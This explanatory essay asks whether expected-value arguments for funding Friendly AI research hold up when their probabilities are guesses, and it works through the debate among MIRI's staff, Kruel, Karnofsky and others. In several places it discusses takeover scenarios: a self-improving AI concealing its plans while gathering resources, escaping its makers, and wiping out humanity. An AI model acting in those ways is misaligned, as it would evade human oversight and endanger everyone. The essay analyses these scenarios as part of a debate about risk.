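# Can expected-value reasoning justify Friendly AI research when its probabilities are extrapolated?

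## What is the expected-value case for Friendly AI research, and which of its numbers are extrapolated?

Friendly AI research was the Singularity Institute's name for work on making very capable artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. The Institute, an American non-profit, is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and most people now call the wider field AI safety. Around 2010, its staff and supporters used an expected-value calculation to ask donors for money. They argued that so many lives depend on how advanced AI turns out that even slightly improving the odds is worth more than what the same money buys from an ordinary charity. Critics, including the blogger Alexander Kruel and the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied that nobody had measured the numbers in this calculation, and that its proponents had extrapolated them by extending trends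 and chains of reasoning well past the cases in which anyone had checked them.

### What the Institute wanted money for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the Institute's founders, gave an early statement of the project in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far beyond that level. He thought an AI that could improve its own design, add hardware and run on transistors much faster than neurons might pass the human level quickly. Safeguards that work only while the AI is not very clever, or while it believes something false, would fail once it improved, and Yudkowsky thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold such a system by force. The designers would therefore have to get its goals right.

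In practice, this work was theoretical. When Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, they said one of their main questions was how to build a system that keeps the same overall goal while it repeatedly modifies its own source code. They were also trying to publish in academic journals and recruit people for a later team. Karnofsky (2011) reports that all of this cost about $500,000 a year, and that the Institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Once the groundwork and the team existed, an attempt to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year.

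The Institute's appeals put the case to donors in economic terms, with an emphasis on expected benefit. In the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, a matching drive that ran until 20 January 2011, Michael Anissimov addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", which he defined as "maximizing the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent".

### Expected value

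The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one phone in twenty breaks in a given year and that a repair costs $300. The expected cost of going without insurance is 0.05 × $300, or $15, so a policy priced at $40 is a bad buy on average, even though it would please the unlucky owner. (When a utility function measures the values, economists speak of expected utility.)

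The same calculation applies to lives. A one percent chance of saving a hundred people counts as one expected life, and so does the certainty of saving one person. Someone who ranks charities by expected lives saved per dollar is indifferent between the two if they cost the same. A donor can therefore have reason to fund a project without thinking it will succeed. Paul Crowley, commenting on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), argued that the donor only has to believe that the expected reduction in risk is not negligible.

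### The size of the stakes

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". When such an outcome happens, it is an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. A conventional world war would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could recover.

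In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it holds about 10¹³ stars and that the human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second. From the literature on speculative engineering, he took a figure of 10⁴² operations per second for the computers that one star could power. Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power of each and dividing by the figure for the brain gives room for 10³⁸ simulated human lives in every century. For readers who doubt that a person can be simulated, he assumed instead 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, or 10²³ in total at any one time. On that more cautious assumption, each second of delay still forgoes more than ten trillion lives.

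Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than colonizing space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny share of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* uses that phrase for the loss from delay and "astronomical stakes" for the loss from never colonizing space. Stakes are astronomical in this sense when we count the very many people who might live in the far future as well as those alive now.

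The count also depends on ethical premises. Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living, that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy, and that when a person lives does not change the worth of their life. He also considered the view that only present people, and those who will exist anyway, matter. If none of them lives long enough to enjoy the settled galaxy, extinction would shorten some six billion lives by about forty years each, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. He concluded that, on this view, preventing extinction is very important but does not outweigh everything else.

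In 2013 Bostrom gave an estimate that assumes neither space travel nor digital minds. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reconstructs this calculation by writing one-millionth of a percentage point as 10⁻⁸ and multiplying it by 10¹⁶ to get 10⁸.

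### The calculation

The case for funding Friendly AI research comes down to a product of three factors:

**expected lives saved = p × r × V**

Here *p* is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody does the extra work. The marginal effect, *r*, is the fraction of that risk the extra work removes, and *V* is the number of lives at stake.

Since *r* is a fraction of the existing risk, it measures what Thorstad calls a relative reduction. If *p* is 10 percent and a programme has an *r* of one in a million, the risk falls from 10 percent to 9.99999 percent. The absolute reduction is *p* × *r*, or one in ten million. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is an absolute reduction, so the *r* needed to achieve it depends on *p*. It is one in ten million if *p* is 10 percent, but one in a hundred if *p* is one in a million.

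Suppose a programme costs $1 million, about one year of MIRI's budget as of 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Let *r* be 10⁻⁶, one in a million, and vary the other two factors. All four rows are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

| p | V | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 billion (people alive now) | 800 | $1,250 |
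| 10⁻⁶ | 8 billion | 0.008 | $125 million |
| 10% | 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's Earth-bound future) | 1 billion | a tenth of a cent |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | $100 |

Thorstad cites a GiveWell estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. To match that, the $1 million programme has to save 200 expected lives. Counting only people alive now, it does so if *p* is at least 2.5 percent, and people who have thought about AI would put the risk on either side of that figure. With *V* at 10¹⁶, the programme beats bed nets as long as *p* is above one in fifty million, which leaves hardly anything to argue about. Because *V* is so large, even a reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million should donate to the programme, since it would save a life for every $100.

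Karnofsky said he would not accept an infinitesimal chance of success as grounds for a project, and the Institute's staff agreed. They said that others might make that argument on their behalf, but that they did not make it themselves. They thought their chance of success was substantial.

In the formula, *r* has the same weight as *p*, though people who argue about the case tend to argue about *p*. Someone who is sure that AI is dangerous and puts *p* at 10 percent, but thinks $1 million of theory removes only one part in 10¹¹ of the danger, also arrives at 0.008 lives saved, at $125 million per life. Karnofsky's position in 2011 was similar in spirit. He agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly one built in time would be astronomically beneficial, but his intuition was that the Institute's particular work would not help bring it about.

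### Where each number comes from

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, presented the reasoning behind *p* in *Shaping the intelligence explosion* at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual public conference. She made four claims: that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one could save us. She gave reasons for each. Blind evolution produced the human mind, so it is unlikely to be anywhere near the upper limit of intelligence. Software can be copied and edited in minutes, whereas raising a human expert takes twenty years. Most goals a machine might have would be better served by using the matter in people and their surroundings for something else. And a designer only has to build one predictable mind, not predict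 every possible mind.

She said she was not relying on Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Her argument was theoretical, so it does not fail if chips stop improving. But there was no machine smarter than people against which to check any of its steps, and their probabilities multiply. A thoughtful person in 2009 could have given each of three successive steps a probability of 80, 50 or 10 percent, which would make the probability of the whole chain 51, 12.5 or 0.1 percent.

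Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec did use trends, dating the arrival of human-level machines by extending curves of computing power. Bostrom cited both but drew a more modest conclusion. He noted that technological forecasts have a poor record, and argued that this counts against confident denial as well, so it would be unwarranted to give less than, say, one percent to a singularity or a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes. This argument uses ignorance to justify a minimum probability, but it doesn't establish whether the true figure is one percent or fifty.

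Salamon closed the same conference with a back-of-the-envelope calculation. According to an unimpressed reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), Salamon used a 7 percent risk from AI and about 7 billion affected lives to conclude that people should fund the Institute. Seven percent of 7 billion is 490 million expected deaths, which is the size of the problem, *p* × *V*. Calculating the value of a donation also requires *r*.

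The evidence is thinnest for *r*. The Institute could count its output, and *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) listed seven research papers, a series of conferences and a "Rationality Minicamp". But estimating the fraction of risk that papers remove takes guesswork. One forum post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, made its guesses explicit. Its author assumed that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would convince the 30 percent of AI researchers who did not yet take safety seriously but could be persuaded. With the AI risk at 10 percent, the absolute reduction per dollar is 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ $10 million, or 3 × 10⁻⁹. The author calculated that this would save "a little over two" lives per dollar, though multiplying by 7 billion people gives 21, and was "instantly suspicious" of such a large result.

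The suspicion was sound, because the calculation equates persuading 30 percent of researchers with removing 30 percent of the danger, at a cost of $10 million. That makes *r* about 0.03 per million dollars, 30,000 times the 10⁻⁶ in the running example. At the lower figure, removing the whole risk would take a trillion dollars if returns stayed constant. Nick Beckstead, who was sympathetic to the cause, wrote in a comment on GiveWell's 2010 post that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower existential risk by one in a billion, though he said he could not show it. On the forum post's assumptions, a single dollar would lower it by three times as much. Another GiveWell commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity's attempt to reduce the risk caused the catastrophe, in which case *r* would be negative.

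*V* looks the most scientific of the three numbers, and it is partly based on observation, since astronomers can estimate how many stars there are. But no one has built the star-powered computers in Bostrom's larger figure, and counting stars cannot tell us whether simulated people would have experiences. Even the Earth-bound 10¹⁶ assumes that people who escape an AI catastrophe would also escape every other threat to their survival for a billion years. Models that drop this assumption, such as Thorstad's, give a considerably smaller *V*.

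### Three kinds of estimate

The one-in-twenty figure for broken phones is a measured frequency, the number of breakages divided by the number of phones. It is a reasonable guide to next year because next year's phones will be much like this year's. The bed-net estimate relies on the same kind of evidence, since researchers can compare deaths in places with and without nets.

Extrapolating a trend goes a step further beyond the data. Moore's law summarised decades of real chips, and a 2010 forecast for 2030 assumed that the trend would continue. It might not have, but the forecaster could check the forecast every year and correct it. Beckstead gives a similar example of a small probability. In some American swing states, the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is around one in ten million. Hardly anyone has seen this happen, but the chance can be estimated from the many elections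 that have been counted.

Some of the numbers are judgements, based on neither a count of past cases nor a curve fitted to them. Salamon's 7 percent is one, and so is the estimate that a hundred papers would persuade 30 percent of researchers. Such numbers may still come from careful argument, and people can compare their reasons for them.

Whether a probability is extrapolated has little to do with how small it is. Karnofsky told Beckstead that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. But he refused to act on a huge payoff attached to a story with "no serious empirical grounding", which he compared to Pascal's mugging, the thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a vast reward dictates the choice. Beckstead answered that someone can decline to name an exact probability and still be confident that it is above some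 minimum. For example, he did not know how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he would say at least one in a thousand.

That reply has some force for *p*, because a floor of about one percent would already support much of the case, but it helps less with *r*. If *p* is 10 percent and *V* is the 8 billion people now alive, the expected cost per life saved by the $1 million programme is $1.25 when *r* is one in a thousand and $1.25 million when *r* is one in a billion. In 2010 nobody had an observation that could show which value of *r* was closer to the truth.

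## Why did early critics reject the case, and how did its defenders answer?

Alexander Kruel was the most persistent critic of this calculation. Between 2010 and 2012 he posted as XiXiDu on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and asked its members in many different ways how an outsider could check the Institute's numbers. He called himself a non-expert. In one comment he described Friendly AI research as the most important cause anyone could support at the time, though he thought there was a limit to what people should do because of a logical argument. By 2012 he had concluded that the Institute was probably a bad choice for donors.

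### A castle in the air

In his early post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), Kruel wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), as the Institute was then called, but had no way to judge whether it was right. The case consisted of estimates nested inside other estimates, and he wanted to know what data supported them. No third party had reviewed the work. He compared the whole structure to a "castle in the air", because a set of ideas can be consistent and still be fiction.

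He also wondered why well-informed people were so calm. Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, presumably knew the arguments, yet neither was telling everyone to fund the Institute.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a donor who is unsure whether the claims are true should multiply the expected benefit by the probability that they are, then give to whichever charity still offers the most per dollar. He said this probability should also account for the difficulty of judging the arguments, which is one more source of uncertainty. He added that people who treat vague odds as worse than known odds end up making inconsistent choices.

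A standard example shows the inconsistency. One urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black, and another holds a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. But if red is less than 50 percent likely in the second urn, black must be more than 50 percent likely there, so a consistent gambler could not prefer the first urn for both bets.

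Yudkowsky's rule shows a donor how to account for a doubt that he has already quantified, but Kruel could not quantify his. Suppose he trusted the reasoning so little that he divided its result by a thousand. With *p* at 10 percent, *r* at one in a million and *V* at 10¹⁶, the $1 million programme would still save a million expected lives, at a dollar each. He would have to divide by five million to make the programme only as cost-effective as bed nets, and the rule gave him no way to choose between the two divisors.

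Another participant asked whether every step in Yudkowsky's argument was so nearly certain that the product of their probabilities was also close to 1. Yudkowsky answered that most of his key predictions were "antipredictions", which sound bold but only deny that something will land in one narrow range. He gave the same answer in his reply under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*. Anyone can predict, without a theory of phone numbers, that a stranger's number does not end in 4417. Yudkowsky argued that machine minds could run at many different speeds, so it would be a coincidence if they ran at ours. He also argued that most possible minds are unfriendly, and that most of the ways people intuitively think of for building a friendly one would fail. He said his essays were long because he had to correct the habit of picturing machines as people. He conceded that only the argument about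 self-improvement came close to being complicated.

This argument works well for speed, because chips and neurons are so different that nobody should expect them to think at the same pace. It is weaker for friendliness, because engineers keep the designs that seem to do what they want rather than picking at random from all possible minds. If they are good at judging which designs do what they want, friendly minds could be common among those people build even if they are rare among possible minds. Yudkowsky's claim that intuitive design methods fail would fill this gap in the argument, but it is an ordinary prediction about engineering and needs its own evidence. Even if we grant the whole argument, it bears only on *p*, not on *r*.

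Professionals also wanted to see the argument written down. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument, so readers had to construct one themselves. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly turn out badly for humanity. When Kruel asked the Institute to publish its probabilities and the steps behind them, Goertzel predicted that the final estimate would be spread too widely to support either the Scary Idea or complacency.

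Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, conceded the critics' point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), agreeing that the Institute's arguments were often vague. He said that writing up hundreds of arguments and replies precisely took a great deal of money and staff time.

### Asteroids, colliders and AI

Kruel also complained that no observation seemed able to refute the case. In a comment whose wording he later reused in a post, he compared AI with two other dangers. Asteroids have hit the Earth and done damage, so we can use the record of past impacts to decide how much to spend on deflecting them. No particle accelerator has destroyed a planet, but physicists have some evidence about whether one could, and most of it is reassuring. He considered the danger from AI "solely based on extrapolation".

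The accelerator is the more awkward example for the Institute. Suppose a physicist concedes a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will end the world. With *V* at 10¹⁶, the expected loss is ten million lives, which almost no discovery could outweigh. Kruel did not think anyone should give up high-energy physics because of such a calculation. Anyone who agrees with him needs a reason to accept the same reasoning as grounds for a donation. A defender could say that the risk from AI is much higher than one in a billion, but the argument would then depend again on *p* rather than on the size of *V*.

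Other commenters thought that Kruel was asking for evidence that people often act without. One pointed out that we routinely buy insurance against events less likely than 1 percent. This commenter said the estimate for AI is uncomfortable because it comes from intuition rather than observed frequencies, but it is still the best anyone has. Another compared the formulas of decision theory with those of ballistics. Nobody can judge the distance of the Moon by eye, this commenter argued, and when a formula contradicts our intuition about something so far outside ordinary experience, the intuition is probably wrong. This is a fair warning about intuition, but gunners could test ballistics formulas by firing the gun.

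Kruel went too far when he said that the case could not be criticised empirically. If self-improving programs always ran into diminishing returns, or if engineers found it easy to give their systems the goals they wanted, the argument would weaken long before anyone built a superhuman machine. Kruel himself proposed a test based on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. He reasoned that if civilisations regularly built machines that consumed everything within reach, astronomers should be able to see the results. But the sky would look just as empty if there were no other civilisations to build an AI, so the observation is weak evidence about what happens to those that do.

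### Where should a maximiser stop?

In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, Kruel argued that the method itself needed limits. He wrote that the formal study of rationality is young and that its tools already lead to alarming choices in some known cases, such as Pascal's mugging and the Lifespan Dilemma. In the Lifespan Dilemma, someone accepts a long series of offers, each giving them a vastly longer life in exchange for a slightly lower chance of survival, and ends up almost certain to die soon.

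Kruel then based an objection on the Institute staff's own belief that nobody yet knew how to specify principles of reasoning that would be safe for a superhuman machine to follow. He asked why we would trust ourselves to act on today's theory of rationality if we wouldn't trust such a machine to do so. One answer is that people are slower than the machine and easier to stop, so they do less harm when the theory is wrong. But people are easier to stop partly because they refuse to act on conclusions that seem mad, which is what Kruel was asking them to keep doing.

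Kruel used "extraordinary implication" to mean one that would have far-reaching consequences if it turned out to be false, not one that was weird. He wanted people to give more weight to those consequences than to the benefits of being right. His example was "quantum suicide". On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so a person who lets such an event decide whether a gun fires will survive in some branches. Some people have concluded that the gamble is harmless. Kruel said he wouldn't try it even if he were highly confident in many-worlds. Commenters correctly objected that many-worlds doesn't imply the gamble is harmless, since the person dies in most of the branches. The example therefore rests on a bad inference, which makes it a poor illustration of the danger of acting on good ones.

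He did better in the comments, where he put the point in terms of probability. If Y follows almost certainly from X, then the probability of both is about the same as the probability of X alone:

**P(X and Y) ≈ P(X)**

A reasoner can keep adding implications in this way while hardly lowering the probability, and each one raises the value at stake. But the evidence doesn't go beyond X. Kruel thought that our confidence is only as good as our trust in the last step that required evidence, and that we should be wary of drastic action that rests entirely on later steps.

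He also worried that a maximiser would always have some larger payoff to pursue. If Friendly AI succeeded and every person received an enormous share of the universe's resources, the reasoning that now supports funding the Institute would then support handing that share to the AI, which might find a way to outlast the end of the universe and support many more beings. Kruel agreed that it made sense to solve Friendly AI first and worry about this later, but the same argument would still apply then. He had noticed that people who worked on existential risk seemed to neglect much of what humans usually value, and their calculation troubled him even though he did not dispute it.

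Kruel observed that in practice everyone stops following expected-value calculations at some point. Nobody leaves a partner they love because the separation would please a larger number of disapproving relatives. Yudkowsky had written that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give five dollars to Pascal's mugger, so he had a limit too, and he seemed to have set it by feel. Kruel asked why Yudkowsky then still called the formulas laws.

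Yudkowsky can defend the word up to a point. The laws of probability constrain how our numbers fit together. The chances of rain and of no rain must add up to one, for example, but the laws don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, in decision theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some function, but their proof doesn't specify which function. Someone can therefore care more about their partner than about the relatives' approval without breaking any law. But a person who turns the mugger away should be able to say which of their probabilities or values made the offer a bad one, and Yudkowsky had admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

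This weakened Yudkowsky's main reply to *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to "exhibit a particular premise or reasoning step" that they reject. Kruel said that he couldn't, and that Yudkowsky couldn't either in the cases that made Yudkowsky uncomfortable. Another commenter added that most of us can tell that a perpetual motion machine won't work without finding the flaw in its design. That is true, but there we can rely on the conservation of energy, a principle with a long experimental record, while Kruel had only his unease to rely on.

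One participant pressed Kruel on what he would use instead. If a formal method is more reliable than intuition but still imperfect, its flaws are a reason to look for a better method, but a poor reason to go back to intuition. Kruel replied that people should test the method, try to improve it and be cautious about its most drastic recommendations in the meantime. Asked which to follow when the method and intuition still conflict, he said he had no clue. He had already conceded in the post that his lines would be arbitrary. This is a problem because someone who found asteroid deflection silly could refuse to pay for it on the same grounds, although Kruel thought the case for it was sound.

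His disagreement with the Institute was narrower than this suggests. In a reply that is evidently his, he accepted a probability (*p*) of at least 20 percent that badly made AI would wipe us out, and agreed that Friendly AI research was a better use of charity than environmental work. But he could not accept writing off most of the Earth's species because of the value (*V*) of colonising a distant supercluster. To convince sceptics such as Karnofsky, he wrote, the Institute had to show that the risk was higher than they believed and that donations could make a difference (*r*).

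### Nine premises

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), Kruel tried to state exactly what a donor had to believe by dividing the case into nine premises. Five concern an AI that rapidly improves itself until it is dangerous, and four concern the Institute.

| Premise | Kruel's reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| P1. Fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible | Extra computing power may bring diminishing returns, and discoveries need experiments |
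| P2. It is physically possible | Theories of intelligence are abstract, and their relation to real minds is speculative |
| P3. It is economically feasible | Antimatter bombs are physically possible too, but making enough for one Hiroshima would take two billion years |
| P4. It is the default result of building general AI | Designers would normally set limits on time, space and energy |
| P5. People will develop general AI quickly | Slow development would let them learn from small mistakes |
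| P6. The Institute can solve Friendly AI | The problem contains many unsolved sub-problems, Pascal's mugging among them |
| P7. The Institute does not increase the risk | Its research could help others build AI, and it might fail to keep its findings secret |
| P8. The Institute does not make the outcome worse than it would have been | An almost friendly AI might create lasting misery |
| P9. It makes sense to support the Institute now | He lists this as a further condition |

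Kruel used P(FOOM), named after the forum's slang for an intelligence explosion, to mean the probability that P1 to P5 are all true. P(CHARITY) is the probability that P6 to P9 are all true, given the first five. He thought the case was weak because so many claims had to be true together.

He supported P1 with a thought experiment in which a hundred of the world's best scientists and military strategists are sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They know far more than the Romans, but the Romans adapt, the ammunition runs out, and the visitors can't make more without modern industry. An AI would likewise need a whole technological civilisation to turn its ideas into power. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden*, addressed to Karnofsky, suggests why the analogy may mislead. If the hardware for AI arrives well before the software, he argued, the world could go from one autonomous AI to ten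 billion as fast as files can be copied. Those AIs would also arrive in a world that already had factories.

Kruel doubted that an AI could hide its plans while it gathered resources. He argued that to improve itself safely, it would have to predict how its successors would behave, and its makers could use the same methods to predict the AI. This argument assumes that the makers understand what they have built. That is reasonable if they wrote every rule in the program, but today's leading systems learn from data, and their developers cannot simply read a system's goals from the billions of numbers it has learned.

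A long list of premises weakens the case only if the case needs all of them. Muehlhauser denied that the danger depended on a sudden takeoff, and gave a shorter argument: machines will eventually do most tasks, they won't necessarily do what we like, there are things we can do to improve the odds, and we should do them now. Someone who thinks explosive self-improvement has a 1 percent chance could accept all four claims. P6 is also stronger than necessary, since a donor only has to believe that the Institute's work lowers the risk by enough to justify the cost, not that it will solve Friendly AI. But Muehlhauser's last two claims largely overlap with Kruel's last four premises, and he defended them only in general terms.

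The most useful part of Kruel's post is a calculation under P6. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60 percent chance of wiping us out and some other danger has a 10 percent chance. Let A be the probability of solving the AI problem if we work on it, B the probability of solving the other one, and *x* the loss from extinction. Work on AI has an expected value of 0.6 × A × *x*, and work on the other danger has an expected value of 0.1 × B × *x*. The two are equal when B is six times A. If the other problem has a 30 percent chance of being solved, work on Friendly AI has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 5 percent.

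*x* cancels because it appears on both sides. A future of 10¹⁶ lives makes work on existential risk look better than bed nets, but it gives us no reason to prefer one existential risk to another. To choose between them, we need to know how likely each danger is and how much our work would reduce it.

Muehlhauser thought the comparison undervalued Friendly AI, which could prevent every other catastrophe, whereas solving some other problem would leave us facing AI a few years or decades later. On Kruel's figures, counting both dangers raises the value of solving AI from 0.6 × A × *x* to 0.7 × A × *x*, so the other problem has to be seven times as solvable, instead of six, to match it. The correction is small because AI already accounted for most of the risk, but it would be much larger for someone who thought the other dangers were greater.

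### Was the probability tiny?

Defenders of the Institute often had to answer the charge that they were multiplying a huge payoff by a tiny chance. The LessWrong post *People neglect small probability events* quotes from GiveWell's interview, in which Karnofsky refused to accept such a calculation as a reason to fund a project. He wanted the project to be credible and workable as well as important.

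The post argues that many people react this way because they treat any probability below some threshold as zero, so debating the exact risk with them is pointless. Yudkowsky replied that his side should debate the probability itself, and said the existential risk from AI was "not under 5%". He had been telling the Institute's people never to answer "the risk is small" with "a small probability is still worth addressing", partly because it sounded like an attempt to shut down the discussion and partly because people say such things when their case is weak.

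Yudkowsky went further in 2011, in an online discussion with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. Egan had accused him and Bostrom of contriving probabilities for wildly unlikely scenarios and adjusting them until their projects ranked first. Yudkowsky wrote that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were easily above 10 percent. He said he would drop AI for the time being if someone could make a good qualitative case that the odds were under 1 percent, because other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, would then deserve the money more.

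Yudkowsky's 1 percent cutoff makes sense if he was comparing AI with other existential risks, as Kruel did with his 60 and 10 percent. It would be bizarre if he was comparing AI with bed nets, because with *V* at 10¹⁶ the $1 million programme beats them at far smaller values of *p*. Yudkowsky was also not relying on tiny probabilities, since he said he would give up at 1 percent, which is far from tiny.

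He therefore had to justify the 10 percent, and LessWrong readers noticed. One asked for calculations to support even 1 percent. Another offered to bet against him at a thousand to one, though nobody would be alive to collect if the bettor lost. A third broke the danger into steps: people build a self-modifying program of human-level intelligence, it improves until they cannot predict it, it escapes, and it is able to kill everyone. This commenter considered every step highly probable, without giving figures, and found it hard to imagine a rational estimate of the combined probability below 12 percent. Four steps at 60 percent each give 13 percent, but at 30 percent each they give 0.8 percent, which is below Yudkowsky's own cutoff. In 2011 it would have been hard to show that either set of numbers was unreasonable.

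*People neglect small probability events* also quotes the mathematician John Baez, who hesitated for a more practical reason. He accepted that some charities probably offered a small chance of doing vastly more good than the usual ones, but said it would take him a while to find one he trusted.

### Karnofsky's verdict on the Institute

Trust in the organisation was also a large part of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (May 2012). He had already explained in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* why he would mark down rough estimates of large benefits. Now he considered the Institute's plan and record, and advised donors not to give to it. Muehlhauser replied point by point two months later.

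Karnofsky thought that any powerful AI designed to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous, because its designers could easily make a mistake. Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was very hard, and said the Institute had spent much of its effort trying to convince people of this. But he argued that if nobody tried to solve it, an unfriendly AI was almost certain. That is a reason not to give up, but it doesn't address the alternative Karnofsky had in mind.

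He distinguished an "agent", which acts to achieve its goals, from a "tool", which works out answers and shows them to a person, who decides what to do. He argued that a very capable tool could help researchers with the theory of Friendliness, and might be so much better at it than they were that all their earlier work would become irrelevant. If so, *r* could be close to zero for research done in 2012, however dangerous AI was. He did not claim that everyone should just build tools.

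Muehlhauser replied that tools have hidden dangers too, and that someone has to be able to tell from a mathematical design what it would do in the real world, whether it is for a tool or an agent. Agents are also so useful that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent. This is a good reason to train specialists, but it does not show that the theory they produced in 2012 would still matter by the time capable machines existed. Muehlhauser valued the team more for its expertise than for any particular result, and said it would judge which research was likely to stay relevant as AI developed. Whether it could judge this well depended on the Institute's competence, about which Karnofsky had separate doubts.

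He wrote that the Institute had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test itself by achieving something outsiders could recognise. Its staff seemed too confident in their own rationality and spent most of their time on things other than AI theory, and two former employees had stolen $118,000 in 2009. Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and that its leaders had often overestimated their own rationality. He said it had since tightened its financial controls and won judgments against the two former employees. It had concentrated on building a movement because it did not yet have the money or the mathematicians for a proper research team. He wanted more feedback on the Institute's work but pointed out that it could not get this quickly from forecasts about the next thirty years.

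He named several things the Institute could do better than others, such as reaching talented young mathematicians in unusual ways and writing up the open problems in Friendly AI. He gave no estimate of how much risk any of them would remove.

Karnofsky suggested that donors determined to support this cause should put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that holds donations until the donor recommends a recipient. They could then wait for a better organisation to appear. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the Institute was probably easier than building a replacement, since it already had supporters, skilled staff and experience. Withholding funds would slow the improvements Karnofsky had asked for.

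## In what sense are priorities built on such estimates unstable?

A donor who ranks causes by *p* × *r* × *V* may find the ranking unstable for four reasons. A modest change to one guess may put another cause on top. A far less likely scenario with a far larger payoff may outweigh everything else. The donor may not know whether the work reduces the danger or adds to it. Finally, the estimated probabilities may change by next year. These problems are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies, and some apply to a malaria charity as much as to AI safety work.

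### When one guess decides the ranking

The running example compares a $1 million programme with bed nets, which save a life for every $5,000 spent. If *V* is the 8 billion people now alive, the programme's cost per expected life saved depends on the other two factors as follows.

| p | r = 10⁻⁷ | r = 10⁻⁶ | r = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,500 | $1,250 | $125 |
| 1% | $125,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
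| 0.1% | $1.25 million | $125,000 | $12,500 |

The programme is more cost-effective than bed nets in three of the nine cases. In the best case it is 40 times as cost-effective as nets, and in the worst case nets are 250 times as cost-effective as the programme. If a donor starts from the middle case in the top row, lowering either guess by a factor of ten changes which charity is more cost-effective.

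Estimates for bed nets vary too, but much less. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites GiveWell's 2018 range of $757 to $3,197 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, to achieve a result as good as preventing a young child's death. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, while the highest cost in the table is 10,000 times the lowest.

A defender of the calculation can reply that an uncertain donor should average over the possibilities. Suppose *p* is 1 percent and the three values of *r* are equally likely. The programme then saves an expected 296 lives at about $3,400 each, which is less than the nets cost per life. But the most hopeful value of *r* accounts for nine-tenths of those lives. If the donor drops it and splits the probability between the other two, the cost rises to about $23,000 per life. Averaging gives the donor a single number to act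 on, but that number depends mostly on how much probability they give the most hopeful value.

With *V* at 10¹⁶, even the worst cell in the table comes to a dollar per life, so the comparison with bed nets is no longer sensitive to *p* and *r*. It becomes sensitive again when the donor compares AI with another existential risk, because *V* then cancels, as it did in Kruel's comparison. A programme against engineered pandemics with a *p* of 1 percent and an *r* of 10⁻⁵ ties with an AI programme at 10 percent and 10⁻⁶, and doubling any one of those four guesses breaks the tie.

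### Pascal's mugging

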